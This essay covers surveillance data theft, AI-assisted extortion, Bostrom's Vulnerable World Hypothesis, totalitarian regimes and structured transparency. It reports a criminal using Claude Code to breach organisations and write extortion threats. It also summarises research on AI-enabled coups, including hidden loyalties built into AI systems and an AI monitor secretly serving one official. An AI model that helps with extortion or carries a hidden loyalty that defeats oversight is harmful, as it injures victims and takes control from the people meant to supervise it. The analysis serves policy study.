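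The FBI announced the arrest of a suspected accomplice on 9 October. ABC News' *FBI arrests suspect in ShinyHunters hack of the bureau's jobs portal* (2026) reports experts' warnings that the data could expose agents and their families to extortion or to "swatting", in which a hoax emergency call sends armed police to someone's home. Bradley's *Authorities Send A Warning To Hackers After Arrest* (2026) reports that an FBI official estimated ShinyHunters had breached more than 140 organisations in a year and taken at least $70 million.

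### What AI adds for a thief

A thief who steals a million files needs somebody to read them, as intelligence agencies did with their archives. Many extortionists avoided this work by encrypting a victim's computers and demanding money to unlock them, which doesn't require knowing what is in the files, but language models can do the reading for them.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to attack at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude helped with the break-ins, then picked out personal, financial and medical records from the stolen data. It also analysed each victim's finances to suggest a ransom. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Claude wrote threats that quoted the victim's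 figures and named regulators who might punish the victim. The options for extorting one victim included blackmailing individual donors.

Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can have the impact of a criminal team. It did not disclose how many victims paid, so the case shows how much work the criminal could automate, but not how profitable it was. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building software to detect similar activity. These measures will be of limited use against criminals who run open-weight models on their own computers.

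AI that reads stolen files cheaply could also make it profitable to blackmail ordinary people. Suppose a thief steals files on 50,000 people, and 100 of the files contain something the person would want to hide. If ten of those people pay $1,000 each, the thief collects $10,000. An accomplice who spends five minutes on each file would need about 4,200 hours to find the 100, which at $10 an hour would cost $42,000, far more than the thief collects. A model that reads each file for one cent would cost $500, leaving a profit of $9,500.

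### Officers who look up their partners

Passwords don't prevent misuse by people who are authorized to have them. In 2016 the Associated Press collected disciplinary records from state agencies and large police departments across the United States. It found that employees who had misused confidential databases were fired, were suspended or resigned more than 325 times between 2013 and 2015. More than 250 other cases ended in reprimands or similar penalties. Some officers had looked up romantic partners, neighbours or journalists.

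These figures are a minimum, because many agencies kept poor records and some officers were never caught. Nobody knows what share of the millions of searches was improper. Intelligence agencies have the same problem. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse in a decade to Congress, several of which came to light only because the employee confessed.

AI-enabled cameras give such an officer more to search. Regulators in Kansas found that the police chief of the small town of Sedgwick had used Flock's number-plate cameras 228 times in about four months to track his former girlfriend and her new partner. He entered reasons such as a missing child. The software logged every search, but this did not protect the couple while nobody questioned the reasons he gave.

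### What cameras do about crime

The case for such cameras is that they prevent crimes and help solve them. Eric Piza and colleagues (2019) combined 76 evaluations from four decades and found that crime was about 13 per cent lower in places with cameras than in comparable ones without. The effect was largest in car parks and not significant for violent crime. Cameras also worked better when staff actively watched the pictures. AI could do that watching cheaply, so newer cameras may prevent more crime, but most of the studies predate them.

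Cameras are more clearly useful after a crime. Matthew Ashby (2017) examined 251,195 crimes recorded by the police force for Britain's railways between 2011 and 2015. Investigators had footage for 45 per cent of them and useful footage for 29 per cent. Railways have unusually many cameras, so these shares are probably lower elsewhere. Footage also played a part in the Minnesota manhunt, when police looked in an abandoned car and found a hat that Boelter had worn on camera (Fortune, 2025).

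Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) compared 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020 and found that homicide and other serious violence fell, relative to other cities, after the police adopted facial recognition. The cities that adopted it may also have improved their policing in other ways, which makes the result less certain.

Nobody has counted the crimes that surveillance data makes possible, so nobody can subtract them from the crimes that cameras prevent. Even with a count, the two would be hard to weigh against each other, because a city may have fewer stolen cars while one woman there can no longer hide from a violent husband. But a city can reduce the harm and keep the benefits of its cameras by closing them to the open internet and supervising officers' searches.

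### Security or smaller collections

An organisation can reduce the harm in two main ways. It can guard its data better, or it can collect less and delete it sooner. The table compares what each approach could have done in these cases.

| Case | Better security | Collecting or keeping less |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico City | Might have kept the hacker out, unless an insider helped | Little help if the hacker followed the attaché live |
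| Minnesota | No help, because the sites serve the public | Fewer addresses for sale, though Hoffman had published his own |
| Flock's open cameras | A password would have prevented it | A shorter archive, but the same live picture |
| Salt Typhoon | Might have stopped some of the intrusions | Fewer old call records, but the same list of active wiretaps |
| FBI jobs portal | An available update might have prevented it | Fewer medical and family records to steal |
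| Sedgwick police chief | Checks on repeated searches could have caught him sooner | A shorter history of each car's movements |

Security helps most where people need live access, because deleting old recordings doesn't stop a hacker from watching live. It can also be very cheap. The Insider reports that the FBI blamed the theft from its jobs portal on a contractor who had not installed an update.

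Security has to work everywhere that a copy exists. If each organisation that holds a set of records has a 2 per cent chance of losing them in any year, a single holder has an 18 per cent chance of losing them within ten years. If ten organisations hold copies and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses them over the same period is 87 per cent. In both of the FBI's breaches in 2026, the intruders got in through an outside company.

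Schneier comments in *Surveillance Used by a Drug Cartel* that whoever builds a surveillance system can't control who will use it. This is too absolute, since a password on Flock's cameras would have kept out nearly everybody. It is closer to the truth for an archive that many organisations copy and keep for years, because a failure at any one of them is enough to leak the data, and nobody can get it back afterwards.

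Deleting data keeps it from thieves, buyers and dishonest employees. If Flock's customers had kept video for seven days instead of 30, an intruder could have downloaded about three-quarters less of it. The drawback is that victims who report a crime late may find the footage gone. Police could make this less common by saving the recordings relevant to a reported crime and letting the rest expire.

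AI strengthens the case for deleting records in particular. If a thief can use a model to search a stolen archive for a few hundred dollars, every extra year of records gives the thief more people to threaten.

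## Bostrom's proposal to monitor everyone to prevent catastrophe

Deleting records protects people from their misuse, but it also leaves a government knowing less about someone planning an attack. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an extreme case of this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he argued that a future invention could make mass killing so easy that only surveillance of nearly everyone would prevent it. The strongest fear about such a system is that whoever controlled it might never lose power.

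### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck.

Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. Building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have the bomb. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass and metal, and banning nuclear physics in one country would not have kept the secret for long, because scientists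 elsewhere would have made the same discovery.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't watch people closely enough to prevent almost all serious crime, and they have no reliable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

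Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this destructive minority. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Persuading half of them to change their minds would reduce the risk only a little, because nobody knows how many people it would take to devastate civilisation with a given invention. If the number could be anywhere from one to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, the chance that 8,000 people are enough is 78 per cent, and the chance that 4,000 are enough is 72 per cent. Halving the group therefore cuts the risk by about 8 per cent, in line with Bostrom's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent.

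The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that technological development need not continue. The first objection is true but does not refute Bostrom, whose argument requires only a few thousand such people. He addresses the second by arguing that stopping all invention would be unrealistic and itself a disaster, though it makes sense to slow dangerous research and speed up protective research. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

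Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That is a fair position, but it means the case for surveillance depends on a technology nobody has found.

### A camera around everyone's neck

Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficient surveillance might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.

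If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the tag or dispatch an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need them. AI and human supervisors watch for abuse by the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers that a government could use the system in other ways.

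Bostrom calculated that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 is a price at which the system would become affordable, and he did not claim that anyone could already build it for that much. It works out at 1.6 cents per person per hour, which would have to pay for the device, the data connection, the AI and the officers. He expected falling prices to make the system feasible soon, and thought savings on ordinary crime could cover its cost.

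Making the system reliable may be harder than making it affordable. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and the system stopped 99 per cent of them, the other 80 would succeed. If a single success could kill billions, the system would need to stop every attempt. Even with a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each one, it would have only a 45 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000.

Doing without close monitoring could also be brutal. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Part of the best case for close monitoring is that it could spare many of them by helping the police tell plotters from everyone else.

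Monitoring individuals would not stop governments from using a black ball. Bostrom imagines, for example, a world in which the nuclear power that struck first would survive. To prevent such an attack, he thinks the world would need global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when their vital security interests are at stake. The Panopticon might also depend on such governance, because if one misused pathogen could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would leave everybody exposed.

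### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom concludes that his hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He does not judge the overall balance or say that anyone should build the Panopticon. Critics sometimes miss this. After a reader objected that *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* had misdescribed Bostrom's argument as a one-size-fits-all plan, its writer conceded that the wording was sloppy.

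Bostrom's practical suggestions are much narrower and mostly concern biotechnology. They include background checks on staff in certain laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine to make their own.

Bostrom considers building the Panopticon in advance and leaving most of its powers unused, because it would take many years to build and governments might have only hours or days to respond to a threat. For example, a blogger might explain how anyone could misuse a newly published laboratory result. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is itself a risk, since somebody might start using those powers. But he argues that a system built carefully in calm times might make tyranny less likely, by removing the need for a worse one built in a panic.

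That reply assumes a system keeps the character of its builders. The Dutch built their population register in peacetime for ordinary reasons, but this did not restrain the occupiers who took it over.

### How past tyrannies ended

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers how long a totalitarian government could last. He writes that such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. The main purpose of the brutality, he argues, was to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. In 2005, he wrote on the economics site Econlib that the best thing one can say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long.

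*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual reasons why totalitarian regimes fall. Resistance tends to succeed when soldiers and officials stop obeying orders, so the table includes it under defection.

| What ended or softened the regime | Example | What total surveillance would change | What it would leave open |
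|---|---|---|---|
| Outside rivals | The Allies defeated Nazi Germany in 1945 | The ruler could catch more spies and foreign agents | Foreign armies could still invade |
| Succession | Political killing fell sharply in the Soviet Union after Stalin died in 1953 | The ruler could find out which possible heirs privately want reform | The ruler still dies, and the heir inherits the system |
| Defection | East German forces let protesters march in Leipzig in October 1989 | The ruler could detect disloyal officers earlier | Many officers could refuse at the same moment |

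Surveillance could do a lot to prevent reform after a ruler's death, because reformers often hide their views while the ruler is alive. Nikita Khrushchev helped carry out Stalin's purges before he denounced Stalin in 1956. If Stalin had been able to listen to every private conversation, he might have chosen a different inner circle. But controlling surveillance does not guarantee that someone will win a succession struggle. Lavrenty Beria ran the Soviet security police when Stalin died, and within four months his colleagues had arrested him with the army's help.

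Dictators' successors have done more to reduce cruelty than to return power to the public. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for another 38 years after Stalin, and the Chinese Communist Party still rules half a century after Mao.

East Germany is a useful test of whether surveillance prevents defection. Its security service, the Stasi, had roughly one full-time employee for every 180 people, as well as a large network of informers. The regime still collapsed within weeks of the Leipzig march, partly because the Soviet Union would no longer use its troops to save it. The forces in Leipzig were also unwilling to shoot, and using AI to read the Stasi's files far faster than its clerks did would not have changed that.

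Surveillance gives a totalitarian government the least help against rival countries, which Caplan considers very important. He put the chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years, and then last for at least another thousand, at 5 per cent. That fell to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not decline, and rose to 25 per cent if only one country remained. He calls these figures guesses, and 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent after what it calls a highly simplified calculation. But Caplan's estimate is 250 times higher with a single country than with no decline in the number of countries, so the global governance in Bostrom's proposal may be more dangerous than the surveillance.

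Caplan warned on Econlib (2008) that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could be preparing the way for a greater threat. Bostrom accepts that a world government captured by the wrong ideology might end political progress permanently. The institutions he has in mind would need only enough power to prevent devastation, so separate countries could survive. But he also says that a single dominant superpower could in theory prevent it. That arrangement would remove the rivals Caplan relies on.

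The choice between the two dangers depends heavily on how bad permanent tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. If a black-ball catastrophe had a 10 per cent chance of happening and global surveillance would prevent nine in ten such catastrophes, surveillance would reduce the risk by 9 percentage points. If permanent world tyranny were ten times as bad as the catastrophe, building the system would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of tyranny by less than 0.9 percentage points. Preventing a recoverable disaster therefore justifies much less surveillance than preventing human extinction would.

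### Power without soldiers or clerks

Defection would matter less to a ruler who no longer needed people. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, and argue that advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. They also warn that someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI that other people rely on, or that a small group could have sole access to the most capable systems. They think heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

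The capabilities they emphasise are weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. A group with these would not have to monitor the population before seizing power, so a country that rejected the Panopticon could still suffer a coup. Surveillance would be more useful to the group afterwards, for finding opponents. A hidden loyalty would also defeat one of Bostrom's safeguards, because the AI meant to watch the freedom officers might be working for one of them.

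This remains a forecast, since no state can yet govern without people. If it came true, a world ruler with total surveillance and an automated army would have little to fear from rivals or defectors. The main remaining chance of change would be the ruler's death, which longer lifespans could delay.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that AI could help small groups make biological and cyber weapons, the kind of danger that leads Bostrom to consider surveillance. But Amodei also fears AI-enabled totalitarianism, and calls for legal limits on AI surveillance and export controls on critical hardware. He has a commercial interest in the export controls, since they would also hold back his company's Chinese competitors.

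According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei lists four technologies that autocracies could use against their citizens: mass surveillance, swarms of autonomous weapons, personalised propaganda and strategic advice from AI. He thinks democracies should use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. A compulsory camera around every neck seems unlikely to pass that test, so a government that follows his rule needs another way to find the few people planning an attack.

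### A search that finds only guns

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that AI could protect privacy as well as threaten it. An officer who opens a suitcase to look for a bomb also sees the diary and the medicine inside, whereas a sniffer dog can detect explosives without revealing anything else. Software could do the same with messages or images by checking for one specific thing and then discarding the data.

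Garfinkel helped develop this idea with Trask and colleagues (2020) in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. Structured transparency means arranging a flow of information so that each party learns only what it needs for an agreed purpose. The table applies the framework's five parts to a scanner that looks for guns in bags at a railway station.

| Part of the framework | At the station |
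|---|---|
| Input privacy: nobody sees the raw data | The scanner sends each image to a sealed computer, which deletes it after the check |
| Output privacy: the answer reveals nothing extra | The officer sees only "gun" or "no gun" |
| Input verification: the data is genuine | The scanner adds a digital signature, so nobody can substitute another image |
| Output verification: the answer comes from the agreed check | The computer proves that it ran the approved software |
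| Flow governance: rules decide who can change the system | The police, a court and an independent inspector must all approve a new question |

Suppose 100,000 bags pass through a scanner in a day and five contain guns. If the scanner finds all five but wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other bags, officers will open about 500 bags without guns, or a hundred for every gun found. That is a poor rate, but about 99,500 bags stay closed, whereas finding the same guns by hand would mean opening every bag.

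The officer must not be able to ask unlimited questions. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but the answers to 33 well-chosen questions can single out one person among eight billion, because 2 to the power of 33 is about 8.6 billion. Trask and colleagues say their methods could let organisations give up less privacy for the same benefit, but are not complete solutions.

### Who chooses the question

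The scanner would work just as well if it searched for banned leaflets instead of guns. Police in Xinjiang ran a search of this kind when they checked Uyghur users of Zapya against groups the authorities distrusted. If a sealed computer had done the comparison, no official would have seen the records of users who did not match, but the police would still have received the list of those who did. Structured transparency can stop officials from learning more than the result of a search, but it can't ensure that the search is just.

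Narrow searches may also spread because their narrowness can exempt them from the need for a warrant. In 1983 the US Supreme Court held that having a dog sniff luggage for drugs in a public place is not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, partly because it reveals only whether drugs are present, so the sniff itself needs no warrant. If courts treated narrow AI searches the same way, the police could run them on everyone's messages without suspecting anyone.

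Requiring several bodies to approve each question is the best protection against both problems. Bostrom suggests the same arrangement for his own system and says there may be no fundamental barrier to it, but he leaves open how likely it is to work in practice. The arrangement would fail if one ruler appointed all the approvers. The sealed computer would then also hide the ruler's questions from outsiders.

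The arrangement also conflicts with the reason for building the Panopticon. If a new weapon left governments only hours to respond, they would need to change the question at once, and a court and an inspector might take too long. An emergency override would solve that, but a would-be tyrant could then bypass both by declaring an emergency. Somebody must also be able to specify what the software should look for. Software can recognise a gun by its shape, but a person preparing an unknown pathogen may look like any other biologist at work.

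Structured transparency is therefore better suited to known dangers than to the unknown ones that worry Bostrom most. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and report only the matches. This screening affects only the people who order DNA, but it would miss a pathogen that nobody had listed. Bostrom accepts that such partial measures protect against only some of the possible black balls.
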